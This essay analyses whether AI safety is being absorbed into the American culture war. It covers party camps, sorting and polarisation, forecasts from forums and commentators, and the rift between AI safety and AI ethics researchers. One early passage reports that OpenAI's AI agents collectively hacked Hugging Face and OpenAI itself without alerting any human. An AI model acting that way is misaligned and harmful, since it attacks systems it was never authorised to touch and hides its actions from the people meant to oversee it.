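# AI safety and the Western culture war: are they entangled, and does it matter to AI risk?

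## What is being claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

AI safety is the research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), especially from advanced systems. For most of its history it was a small field, and neither major American party paid it much attention. People now ask whether it is becoming another issue in the culture war, the long conflict between political camps over identity, morality and ways of life, and whether that would affect the dangers the field tries to prevent. The question became more urgent in September 2026, when President Donald Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development with a post blaming an "AI Hoax" on "Radical Left" Democrats and likening it to their "Global Warming Scam", according to the Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*.

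Someone who says that politics "affects" AI risk may mean that party loyalty shapes what people believe about the danger and what they are willing to do about it, or that politics changes how large the danger is. Surveys and experiments can show fairly directly that party loyalty shapes beliefs. To show that politics changes the size of the danger, researchers would also have to trace how those beliefs affect laws, budgets or the conduct of AI companies, and how those effects make AI systems more or less dangerous.

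### AI risk, AI safety and AI ethics

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, including loss of human control or human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Most of the major figures in AI theory and development signed it, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. A small example of loss of control came in 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that swarms of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*.

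AI ethics is research and advocacy focused on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. People in this field study, for example, how a hiring program or a face recognition system picks up biases from its training data. Some of them see talk of human extinction as a distraction from these harms.

Gage points out in *The AI Factions*, a field guide to the American debate, that "safety" means extinction risk to one camp and bias and discrimination to another. So a poll question or a bill about "AI safety" may draw support from people with quite different dangers in mind.

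### What "culture war" means

The phrase "culture war" became widely used in America through the sociologist James Davison Hunter, whose 1991 book *Culture Wars: The Struggle to Define America* described a struggle between the orthodox and the progressive. In Hunter's account, the orthodox hold that moral truth is fixed, universal and divine in origin, while progressives hold that it develops and depends on context. The disputes he examined included abortion, school prayer and gay rights. Journalists and politicians have since applied the phrase to almost any heated quarrel, which makes it too broad to help test a claim. The narrower sense is conflict between political camps over identity, morality and ways of life, as distinct from ordinary disputes over policy detail.

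California requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, and people can argue about whether 15 is the right number without bringing anyone's identity into it. By contrast, a Defense Department post from September 2026 read "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised American dominance in AI. Effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, and much early AI safety funding and staff came from it. The post set a group of people against the nation and contained no policy detail to dispute.

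In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders uses a chart to show how culture entered party politics. The horizontal axis shows economic views, from redistribution to free markets, and the vertical axis shows social views, from liberal to conservative. He draws the line that best separates the two party coalitions. In 1960 the line was nearly vertical because economics divided the parties, and plenty of social conservatives voted Democratic. Between then and 1996 the line rotated as cultural disputes also came to divide the parties. The question is whether this line also separates opposing opinions on AI, or whether those opinions are mixed on both sides.

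### Politicisation, polarisation and sorting

An issue becomes politicised when parties and their leaders take opposed public positions on it. Attention alone is not enough, since a hurricane can get plenty of attention without dividing the parties. A split between leaders also doesn't show that voters are split. The simplest measure for voters is the partisan gap, which is the percentage of Republicans giving an answer minus the percentage of Democrats giving it. The sign matters because the parties' views of AI have crossed over since 2021.

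A gap can widen in more than one way. Issue polarisation happens when the two parties' supporters move apart in their views on an issue. Sorting happens when views on one issue come to line up with party, or with views on other issues, even if nobody's view becomes more extreme. Suppose a town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and a pollster asks them whether the government should slow AI down, leave it alone or speed it up.

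| | Democrats (slow / leave / speed) | Republicans (slow / leave / speed) | Whole town (slow / leave / speed) | Partisan gap on "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 / 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 60 / 80 / 60 | −20 |
| After sorting | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 / 60 | 60 / 80 / 60 | −60 |
| After polarisation | 80 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 80 | 100 / 0 / 100 | −60 |

In the sorted town, the 20 Democrats who want to speed AI up have become Republicans, and the 20 Republicans who want to slow it down have become Democrats. Nobody has changed their mind about AI. In the polarised town nobody has changed party, but everyone in the middle has moved to the side their party already leaned towards. A pollster who published only the gap would print −60 for both towns. To tell them apart you have to look at the middle, which holds 80 people in one town and none in the other. (The terms do overlap, since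 sorting also leaves the average Democrat further from the average Republican. What separates them is whether the middle emptied.)

The example is modelled on one in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, by Morris Fiorina, a political scientist at the Hoover Institution. He argued that the American public had mostly sorted, with the middle about as large as in the 1970s but no longer at home in either party. He also found that politicians and activists sort first and the public follows, sometimes very slowly. On abortion, delegates to the parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans did not start to separate until after 1992.

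Houston's *Polarization, Partisan Sorting, and the Politics of Education* found a similar pattern in education policy, using national surveys from 2007 to 2022. Partisan gaps widened on many school issues, mostly through sorting, with some real polarisation on the most divisive ones. The sorting came overwhelmingly from people changing their opinions to fit their party rather than switching parties. The party-switchers in the invented town are therefore the rarer kind, but the table would look the same if those 40 people had stayed in their parties and swapped opinions.

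People may change their opinions to fit their party because of party cues, which are signals from a party or its leader about which position its supporters should hold. In a study listed by EdWorkingPapers, Houston and his co-authors analysed 18 survey experiments, run between 2009 and 2021, that measured how an endorsement by a prominent partisan official affected American adults' support for an education policy. The endorsements typically did little to move the public as a whole toward the official's position, and mostly widened the gap between the two parties' supporters. If AI works the same way, a president who calls AI risk a hoax might persuade few people on balance but still widen the partisan gap considerably. This would need to be tested for AI, which the parties have argued about for much less time than schools.

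### The camps

The American right has at least two opposed camps on AI. The tech right consists of investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and light regulation, including David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They argue that delay would let China take the lead, and they favour pre-emption, a federal rule that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The populist right distrusts technology companies and fears AI's effects on work, family and faith. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, speaks of "technofeudalism", and Senator Josh Hawley has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity.

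*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, puts most elected Republicans in a third group that generally favours business and growth, is not very committed on AI and is open to persuasion, though it sides with the tech right more often than not. If the party settles on one position, it will be because this group moved towards one camp.

The AI safety camp fears catastrophe from advanced systems and wants governments to regulate the companies that build them. Its prominent members include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Effective altruists provide much of its funding. The AI ethics camp wants society to deal first with the harm that AI already does. Its best-known advocate is Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of system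 behind chatbots.

The last camp is progressive critics of corporate power, whom Gage calls AI Populists. Gage says their defining question is "who has power?", while the other camps start from what AI is. AI Populists tend to treat job losses, surveillance and deepfakes both as real problems and as a way to recruit people to a larger fight over concentrated wealth. Many campaign to halt the construction of data centres.

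### Three claims and their tests

The claim that party politics is absorbing debates over how to govern AI is descriptive, so people can check it now. Two articles in The American Conservative suggest that the situation may be changing quickly. In August 2026, the writer on the divided right called AI a rare important issue on which politicians, commentators and voters "are still making up their minds". The next month, a senior editor warned in *The Left Is Right About AI* that the debate had moved closer to the "Partisan Polarization Vortex". The editor's evidence was that many on the right had responded to a proposal for slower development from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, by attacking his motives.

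If absorption is under way, party leaders should take opposite sides in public, and votes in Congress and the state legislatures should split by party. Surveys should show ordinary Democrats and Republicans moving apart, starting with the most politically active, and a person's view of AI should become easier to predict from their view of, say, climate policy. Bills that pass by wide margins with sponsors from both parties would count against absorption, as would disagreements within each party that are stronger than the disagreement between them. But Fiorina's history of abortion politics shows that leaders can divide decades before voters do, so a small partisan gap today would not mean the gap will stay small.

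AI can also become an issue in party politics without becoming part of the culture war. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, treats AI as a new arena of party conflict, but the conflict it describes is over whether AI threatens or benefits workers, and whether the state should regulate it, invest in it, retrain people or compensate them. Parties have fought over such questions for a century, and those fights are not usually called a culture war. To show that AI has entered the culture war, we need evidence that the camps are fighting over who people are and how they should live.

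Absorption would not necessarily harm AI safety, either. garrison (2026) argues that a partisan who takes up an already popular cause benefits and the cause loses nothing. The argument appears in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post's examples make the argument plausible, but they come from other issues, such as Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism, so data on AI are still needed.

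The claim that AI will be the culture war's main front is a prediction. A contributor to The Motte, a discussion forum, made it in late 2023 in *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, soon after Forbes had named the physicist Guillaume Verdon as the founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement against the regulation of AI development. The writer divided people into four groups:

- opponents of AI, from those who want a pause to those protecting jobs
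- effective altruists, and officials who make use of them
- accelerationists, often aligned with American corporations
- followers of Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who want technology that favours defence and spreads power widely

This map, the writer expected, would come to matter more than the ordinary one of left and right.

The writer on The Motte foresaw a new political divide that would outgrow the existing one. This is nearly the opposite of absorption, in which views on AI split along the existing party line, so the same fact can support one claim and weaken the other. For example, Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders headlined the same Washington conference in September 2026 to demand limits on AI, which is evidence for a new divide and against absorption. Saunders also holds that AI cuts across the existing divide.

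The prediction has no date, so it cannot strictly fail. It gains support if AI comes to matter more than immigration or abortion in deciding people's votes, and if people argue about AI as a question of morality and identity. It loses support if AI stays a low priority for voters or, I think less obviously, if voters care a great deal about AI but mainly because of wages and electricity bills.

 

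Another LessWrong post, *Why do futurists care about the culture war?*, comes closest to stating explicitly that the culture war is irrelevant to AI risk. Its writer was puzzled that people like Elon Musk and Peter Thiel spend so much effort on the culture war, since most of its disputes should dissolve after the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence and technology changes beyond recognition. For example, nobody would need to migrate to escape poverty, and new technology would spare people the choice that makes abortion so bitterly disputed. This reasoning concerns a future in which AI has already gone well, so the broader claim that the culture war has no bearing on whether AI goes well needs separate support.

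Part of the broader claim is surely right, because an election does not change whether a particular AI system would let its operators shut it down. But elections may change which systems companies build, how quickly, and who inspects them first. Refuting the claim would require showing that party cues shift public opinion, that opinion moves lawmakers, that lawmakers pass, block or pre-empt a rule as a result, and that this changes what AI companies do. If a safety measure failed on a party-line vote and would have required a company to do something it was not already doing, that would be strong evidence that the culture war matters to AI risk. Evidence against this would include companies behaving the same under either party's rules, or AI progressing too fast for any legislature to keep up. Researchers can observe most of this chain, but they can only estimate how changes in what companies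 do affect the likelihood of a catastrophe.

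## The arguments: a culture war irrelevant to AI risk, or one fought mainly over AI

Writers who think the culture war has no bearing on AI risk usually mention the view in passing and rarely argue for it. In the Motte thread under *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, for example, a commenter objected that a map of AI opinion put two groups who despise each other in the same corner. The map's author replied that "legacy politics is less important than policy regarding AI". Even the LessWrong post about futurists covers only a future that has gone well. A proper defence would need four arguments, about technical facts, logic, geography and the use of people's time. Nobody seems to have put them together, so the set shouldn't be attributed to any one writer.

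### The technical argument

One argument is that the culture war cannot make AI more or less dangerous, because voters' opinions cannot determine whether an AI system will obey its operators, just as they cannot determine whether a bridge will carry a lorry.

That is true of a system that already exists, but the danger also depends on which systems companies build and what checks they run first. Suppose the next generation of AI systems has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and compulsory inspection would cut this to 2.5%. If an inspection law has a 60% chance of passing, the overall risk is 0.6 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.5%. If the issue turns into a party fight and the law's chance of passing falls to 20%, the risk rises by three percentage points, to 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.5%.

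These numbers are illustrative, and others would give a different answer. If inspection cut the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, the same party fight would add 0.2 points. So one version of the technical argument is respectable, namely that politics matters little if no law could do much good. A writer in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, came close to this in spring 2023, arguing that there is no button that would pause AI and that no worldwide authority could get every government to agree. The writer still drew a political conclusion, that America should not let the safety debate slow it down because a rival might get there first.

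Political questions remain whether controlling AI turns out to be very easy or nearly impossible. The Motte post quotes a statement by a group of self-described optimists, including Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, researchers who think AI is much easier to control than people feared. For them the open question is who will control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is at the other extreme. In a passage that a commenter quotes in the same thread, he expects a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups have the most dangerous kind of AI. He says somebody must use that time to stop everyone else from building it, but that no act sufficient to do so is anywhere near politically acceptable.

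Casper, an AI researcher, argues more broadly that institutions will never finish the job of keeping AI safe. If Casper is right, people would have to keep applying even a technical solution, whichever party was in government.

All this shows that politics is relevant to AI risk. Someone who thinks the culture war is irrelevant could accept that and still say that arguments about abortion have nothing to do with AI risk.

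### The argument from logic

A view on abortion, immigration or gender implies nothing about AI. People who oppose abortion and people who support abortion rights can both want AI slowed down without contradiction.

The logic is right, but voters in a two-party system can't choose positions issue by issue. Ten yes-or-no issues allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of views, and an American voter chooses between two of them. Someone who picks a party for its position on immigration therefore also helps elect politicians who hold its position on AI. Education surveys suggest that many such voters will later adopt the party's other positions as their own.

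Some people also derive their views on AI from the same premises as their views on older moral questions. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), the technology writer Jon Stokes interviewed Steve Bannon, who holds that the Holy Spirit makes humans in the image of God and that AI's builders are usurping that role. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate, told the 2025 National Conservatism Conference that transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humans beyond their natural limits, is a new form of old evils such as eugenics and euthanasia. She bases her positions on both euthanasia and AI on a belief about the dignity of human life.

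Shared moral premises like this one make some positions on AI more natural without requiring any of them. Bovard wants America to stay ahead in AI and praises its uses in healthcare and transport. Stokes is a Christian who believes in supernatural evil but doubts that superintelligence is coming, and compares talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire.

The other reply concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Once engineers know how to align a system, someone has to choose the values. Stokes explains that OpenAI had people rate answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, and trained it to produce more of the kind they liked. OpenAI's paper acknowledged that this matched the system to the preferences of a specific group, mainly the raters and OpenAI's researchers, and not to human values in general. Stokes likens arguments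 over this stage of training to arguments over a canon, such as which books belong in a library and who gets to choose.

The City Journal writer had anticipated this in 2023. Debates about AI were not yet splitting along party lines, but fights over "safety" in gun policy, school libraries and campus speech had begun to spill into them. In one of the writer's examples, a user asks ChatGPT to name a character in *Huckleberry Finn* whose name contains a racial slur. Should the program print the name, pretend not to know it, or admit to knowing it and decline?

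A sceptic can fairly answer that none of this concerns catastrophe. Whether a chatbot prints the slur has no bearing on its ability to escape its operators. The link to AI risk is indirect. Developers use late-stage training both to shape a chatbot's manners and to make it follow instructions, so a campaign over manners could lead to rules that affect both. It also matters more who picked the values of AI systems as those systems become more powerful. The examples show that moral disputes have reached AI products, but they do not show that these disputes raise the chance of losing control of AI.

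### The argument from geography

The culture war is largely American, while AI systems run worldwide and could cause harm anywhere. On this argument, US disputes over issues such as pronouns are a poor guide to what will happen with AI in countries such as China.

But the leading AI labs that Stokes names, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, are all American. A rule that Washington imposes on them, or decides not to impose, affects people in countries that have no say in it. American party politics is even harder to avoid with a treaty. A treaty needs approval from two thirds of the US senators present, which means 67 votes when everyone attends. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty limiting AI would need support from both.

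The geographical argument does limit how much of AI risk the culture war could explain. If American companies stopped tomorrow and Chinese ones carried on, American politics would have accounted for only part of the risk. How large a part depends on how far apart the two countries are in AI and how China regulates its own companies. For readers outside the United States, the argument is also a useful warning against assuming that opinion elsewhere divides along American party lines.

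### The argument about attention, and the asteroid

If all of the above were correct, people who fear AI should spend no time on the culture war. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes the most developed case for something like this, using the analogy of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress, founds an institute to deflect it, and tweets constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people who see her tweets start to wonder how real the asteroid is, and to regard it as one more political cause.

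The essay argues that staying out of politics would be absurd for AI safety, a movement seeking regulation, liability for rich companies and treaties with rivals. It separates two kinds of politics. Load-bearing politics is what the cause cannot do without, such as licensing AI developers or limiting compute (the computing power used to train systems). Hobby politics is everything else, including opinions on feminism, immigration and whether San Francisco should build more houses. Each hobby opinion reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who don't already agree.

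From this the author derives three rules:

- AI safety organisations should take no position on anything but AI.
- The more public a person's role in the movement, the more private their other causes should be.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate supporters on both left and right, because an appeal to universal values won't keep the issue bipartisan by itself.

This is the irrelevance claim in one sense, since the subject matter of the culture war has no more bearing on AI risk than zoning has on the asteroid's path. But the advice makes sense only if partisan feeling influences whether people take AI risk seriously. Otherwise, the astronomer could tweet about zoning and do no harm.

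Anecdotes won't settle whether people lose credibility by posting about partisan subjects, because two people can draw opposite lessons from the same activist. A commenter tested the idea on Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who posts about climate change almost daily alongside foreign politics and petty disputes over terminology. The commenter had never doubted that Stallman cared about the climate. The author replied that Stallman showed the opposite, because he had excellent ideas and repeatedly damaged them by communicating badly. An experiment might settle the question if researchers showed people the same warning about AI from a scientist who posts about partisan subjects and from one who doesn't.

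The distinction is also sometimes blurry. Immigration policy stops being hobby politics when it decides whether a foreign AI researcher gets a visa, as does free speech when a legislature considers what chatbots may print. Another commenter pointed out that many people in AI safety see their various causes as one problem, a failure of societies to coordinate, so they don't consider their other causes separate from AI safety.

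### Political thinking as part of safety work

The commenter mentioned Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued that the field needs more political thinking. Speaking to effective altruists before the 2024 presidential election, Ngo said AI safety had started as a set of ideas, grown into organisations, and then begun to influence governments. The penalty for error changes along the way. A badly run start-up goes bankrupt, but a badly designed regulation can do lasting harm, so people who want to shape regulation need to understand the political forces around it. Ngo's cautionary example was environmentalism, which he accused of helping to cause climate change by blocking nuclear power. (He admitted to being deliberately provocative and asked listeners to take his claims at about 80% strength.)

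Ngo also theorized that the existing divide would split AI safety itself. People who fear that technology gives individuals too much power see AI risk as anarchy. They typically worry about a terrorist using a chatbot to design a biological weapon, and they typically favor central control. People who fear bureaucracy see AI risk as a concentration of power, in which a few officials or companies use AI to steer everyone else, and they want to spread the technology widely. Ngo associated the fear of anarchy with Democrats and East Coast elites, and the fear of concentrated power with Republicans and Elon Musk. He considered both fears reasonable and proposed modeling AI rules on the American constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny through checks and balances.

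If Ngo is right, the culture war influences which dangers people notice as well as how much they worry. This seriously challenges the claim that the culture war is irrelevant to AI risk, because a movement that notices only the danger from terrorists might hand governments the power that the other side fears. It would also make the astronomer's problem harder, since she would need some political understanding just to know which political questions matter.

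Ngo's own talk shows the risks of this advice, though. He said that American growth had been twice Europe's over twenty years and put this down to regulation. A reader replied that from 2000 to 2022 output grew by about 55% in America and 35% in the European Union, but their populations grew by about 20% and 5%, so output per person grew by roughly 29% in both. Other readers produced figures showing a widening productivity gap, so the question is still open. Ngo had warned his audience that he was well outside his expertise. A field that takes up political thinking will make a lot of mistakes of this sort in public.

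It will also look partisan. In *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, Ngo recommended ideas from the new right for thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One reader asked whether the left and right labels were needed, because they turned a discussion of the ideas into a political statement, and suggested presenting them as three neglected ways of thinking about AGI. Ngo's argument still holds without the labels, which suggests that AI safety could do the political thinking he asks for while avoiding some of the harm feared in the asteroid essay.

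### The prediction on The Motte

In the first days of December 2023, a forum member with the handle DaseindustriesLtd, known there as Dase, forecast that AI would be the culture war's most important front. Effective accelerationism had begun about eighteen months earlier, with a Twitter post in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

Dase had several reasons. Arguments about AI concern philosophy and practical visions of the future, which Dase found more worthwhile than quarrels over transgender people and traditionalists, and the stakes are higher. Dase also described a mechanism that could produce a lasting conflict. AI safety advocates, on this account, were working their way into established institutions to get the force of law behind them, and industry and popular culture were developing "contrarian antibodies" in response. Every success for the advocates would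 then create more opponents. (Dase was no neutral observer, and called the advocates' networks "quasi-Masonic".)

New camps were also forming around AI itself. They included effective accelerationism, the optimists and d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's philosophy, in which the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. In nine Twitter polls, Buterin asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin conceded that each poll was small, and people who answer Twitter polls don't represent the public. But the results suggest that these respondents feared concentrated power more than they minded waiting for the technology.

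Dase explained the two axes of the "compass" only when a commenter asked. One is how far people want to accelerate technology, and the other is how much central power over individuals they will tolerate.

| | Slow AI down | Speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates power in few hands | Effective altruists who want one benevolent AI in charge, and officials who make use of them | Effective accelerationists, often allied with American corporations and the defence industry |
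| Wants power spread out | Opponents of AI, people protecting jobs, AI ethics campaigners | Followers of d/acc |

The lower left corner shows why Dase expected this compass to displace the ordinary one. It groups a trade unionist worried about wages, a religious traditionalist and a campaigner against biased algorithms, who would all restrict AI but disagree about nearly everything else.

One commenter on the map, who wanted AI development stopped altogether, denied sharing a camp with people who object to particular applications but have little quarrel with powerful models as such. Dase answered that the two groups would converge as AI advanced, since both were defending their own relevance. Another commenter pointed out that the map had no place for people who think AI is overrated, and proposed asking three questions instead of two: how much AI will change things, whether the change is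 good, and whether government or private companies should manage it. Dase replied that people who expect little from AI have no strong policy to pursue. But someone can regard AI as a shoddy product that makes the internet worse and campaign hard against it for that reason.

The most damaging objection was that Dase had offered no evidence that the compass exists. Researchers find the main dimensions of public opinion by asking many people many questions and seeing which answers go together. Dase had instead sorted the people who argue about AI online, who are a different population from the electorate. Another commenter expected even a real compass to reduce to a single axis, as ordinary politics tends to, with large companies, the federal government and opponents of AI at one end and small firms, China and accelerationists at the other.

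People have claimed before that technology had made left and right obsolete. FM-2030, a transhumanist writer active during the Cold War, called conservatives, liberals and radicals all "down" because they accepted the human predicament, and proposed an "up" politics of overcoming every limit. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* treats this position as deeply ideological itself, although FM-2030 claimed to have left the old divisions behind. Elections are still organised around left and right. Dase has a stronger case than FM-2030 did because AI is now a product that people use and companies sell, which gives people more to fight about.

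### Bannon's "central issue of our time"

Dase was an anonymous writer on a small forum, whereas Bannon has an audience and a political movement. Stokes interviewed Bannon a few days after AmFest 2025, the annual conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, where Bannon had publicly attacked the commentator Ben Shapiro. The American right was fighting over Israel and media figures such as Tucker Carlson and Candace Owens. Bannon dismissed these disputes as "noise" and compared them to a school cafeteria. He told Stokes that AI was "the central issue of our time". He framed it as a contest over whether technology executives or the American people decide the country's direction, and expected it to dominate the 2026 midterm elections.

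That is a campaigner's statement, and campaigners tend to describe their own cause as the central one. Bannon also complained that he couldn't get anybody to talk about the issue, which would be surprising if it were already central. His remarks are better evidence of what one faction wants than of what voters will care about.

Stokes offers a reason to expect the fight to grow. He sorts the disputes into material ones, over water, electricity and jobs, and spiritual ones, over superintelligence, whether chatbots corrupt people, and whose values they carry. He sees all of them as disputes over whether a few people or many will hold the power of AI. This is close to the vertical axis of Dase's compass, although Stokes wrote more than two years later and for political operators instead of forum members.

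The distinction between the two groups matters because a fight over wages and electricity bills need not be a culture war. Stokes, however, thinks the material complaints are partly a proxy for a struggle over who rules. He says data centres account for roughly 0.2% of American freshwater use and considers the alarm about water mostly baseless, but says the populist right and the left both raise it to weaken technology billionaires. If he is right, surveys that count complaints about water as purely economic will miss part of that struggle. The spiritual disputes fit the narrow meaning of culture war without any such interpretation.

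Silver, in *The singularity won't be gentle*, also expects more political trouble than most people do, partly because Silicon Valley is rich, insular and bad at politics, and partly because the left has failed to understand AI and will react more strongly when it does. His reasons suggest a large backlash, but it could still follow the old party lines.

### The rival forecast: left and right absorb AI

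Other forecasters expect AI to divide people along existing political lines. In one version of this argument, which has circulated among AI safety writers, business owners gain because automation cuts their wage bills, manual workers gain because they get cheap legal and medical advice, and educated professionals lose their jobs. In America, professionals already tend to support the left and the other two groups the right, so the left would resist AI, the right would embrace it, and AI would become another issue in the culture war.

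In a second version of the forecast that the culture war will absorb AI, the parties' sides are reversed. In a speech that Krugman quotes in *The Road to MechaHitler*, Vice President JD Vance described a view in which cryptocurrency is naturally conservative and AI is "a left-leaning or a communist technology". Vance thought this somewhat overstated, but if the view caught on, Republicans might come to distrust AI as a tool of central control.

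The left's position is no easier to pin down. A commenter on *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* believes that the left decided years ago to avoid AI and suppress it by regulation, and wants the safety movement to join the left. The essay's author replies that the left mostly thinks AI is a scam, which makes it an odd ally for people who think AI may be the most powerful technology ever built. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* likewise says that the left as a movement has largely declined to engage with the subject. A faction that doubts AI's power may still vote for strict rules, but probably rules about deepfakes and bias rather than those that would prevent a loss of control.

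The crux between absorption and a new divide is the effect of job losses, on which forecasters disagree. *The current AI strategic landscape* argues that mobilising the public probably requires an event that breaks up existing political groupings, and that AI job loss is the most likely one. The version of absorption that starts from winners and losers holds that job loss is what keeps those groupings intact. Which view is right depends largely on who loses work first. Stokes expects junior office staff and customer service workers to go early, and reports that the software company Salesforce cut 4,000 support staff. Support staff are not an obviously Democratic bloc, as university professors are. Job losses may also affect the families of people whose own jobs are safe, such as a plumber whose daughter hoped to become a paralegal.

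### Telling the forecasts apart

A widening partisan gap on AI would suggest that the existing culture war is absorbing the issue, but a single survey can't show whether party is shaping people's views on AI or AI is beginning to reshape the parties. It would be more useful to follow voters whose views on AI conflict with their party's, such as a Republican who wants AI slowed down under a Republican president who doesn't. If AI is becoming the main front, we should expect some voters like her to start choosing candidates by their position on AI, and eventually to leave the party over it. If the existing culture war is absorbing AI, we should expect her to keep her party and change her mind about AI.

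| What to check | AI becomes the main front, on its own map | AI slots into left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Voters whose party and AI views conflict | Change candidate or party | Change their view of AI |
| Best predictor of support for AI rules | Attitudes to technology and concentrated power | Party, or views on older issues |
| Disputes over AI inside each party | Grow as AI becomes more important | Fade as leaders settle on a line |
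| Critics of biased chatbots and people who fear extinction | Back the same restrictions, as Dase predicted | Work together only where their party allies do |

If the culture war is irrelevant to AI risk, then which side wins won't change how AI companies behave, or won't change it enough to affect the risk.

Dase and Bannon agree with people who call the culture war irrelevant that today's quarrels are the wrong guide to AI. Someone could consistently believe that the abortion debate has no bearing on AI risk and that a fight over AI will one day dwarf it. They disagree about what a person who fears AI should do in the meantime. If the culture war is irrelevant, an AI safety researcher can ignore it and do the technical work, but if Dase is right, the camps will be fighting over that work. The asteroid essay's rules would keep the astronomer out of arguments about zoning, but they wouldn't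 help once people had made deflecting the asteroid a test of which side they were on.

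## The research field: who the scholars are, whom they work with and what "safety" covers

If AI safety is becoming one side of a culture war, signs of it may appear among researchers before they appear among voters. Researchers in the AI safety and AI ethics camps already quarrel with each other, and onlookers often see this as a political dispute between rich technologists and progressive activists.

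### The quarrel between safety and ethics

The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to wait at least six months before training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of its angriest critics were researchers who had spent years studying the dangers of AI. They objected that the letter dealt with speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing.

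Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, collected the grievances on both sides. Ethics researchers complained that safety researchers belittled their work, and that companies that had fired people for raising ethical problems now spent heavily on safety. They also suspected that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would reach them too. Safety researchers complained that critics called them alarmist or pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments, and that some traced all their concerns to racism or eugenics. At ethics conferences, safety researchers asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI, which is normal in their own circles, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

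*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two arguments behind the grievances. In the distraction argument, the ethics side claims that money, talent and attention are limited, so work on an unlikely catastrophe postpones justice for people AI is harming now. In the scoping argument, the safety side claims that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

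The distraction argument depends on both camps drawing on the same funds. If a donor who gives money to prevent human extinction would otherwise have given it to malaria research, the ethics camp has lost nothing. Thorburn and colleagues note that safety researchers sometimes dispute that resources are imbalanced at all. They think the deeper disagreement is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see almost any spending to prevent it as waste, while someone who puts it at 10% will see the ethics camp as working on minor problems in the face of a catastrophe.

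An early essay, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, shows how the camps acquired political labels. It links the "doomsayers" with a wealthy tech elite, effective altruism, cryptocurrency and Elon Musk. It describes many leading "reformers", its name for the ethics camp, as women, people of colour or LGBTQ, and notes that they give their organisations names like the Algorithmic Justice League. The essay openly sides with the reformers, acknowledges that nobody had taken a census, and relies on hearsay for some of its claims about rich individuals. It is therefore weak support for a conclusion readers could easily draw from it, that safety belongs to the libertarian right and ethics to the progressive left.

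Opponents have also switched from placing the safety camp at one end of politics to placing it at the other, although its central worry has remained loss of control. By September 2026 Trump was blaming calls for a slowdown on the "Radical Left", and the Defense Department was setting "Americanism" against effective altruism.

Thorburn and colleagues call the division a false binary. They argue that people on both the left and the right take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously, and that others on each side dismiss it. Many researchers also hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype, and both camps think technology companies neglect their responsibilities. Some of the evidence is thin. Thorburn and colleagues cite only a few articles on the left-right point, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check every grievance.

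The more useful warning in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, a 2024 version of the work by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, is that once opinions sort into two exclusive packages, each side loses its "surprising validators", the people on the other side who sometimes say it is right. A conservative who campaigns against biased hiring software is one, because other conservatives may listen to her. If each camp came to match a party, there would be fewer people like her, and each side would find it easier to assume the worst of the other. The paper cites climate change and Covid-19 as debates where this kind of division weakened the collective response.

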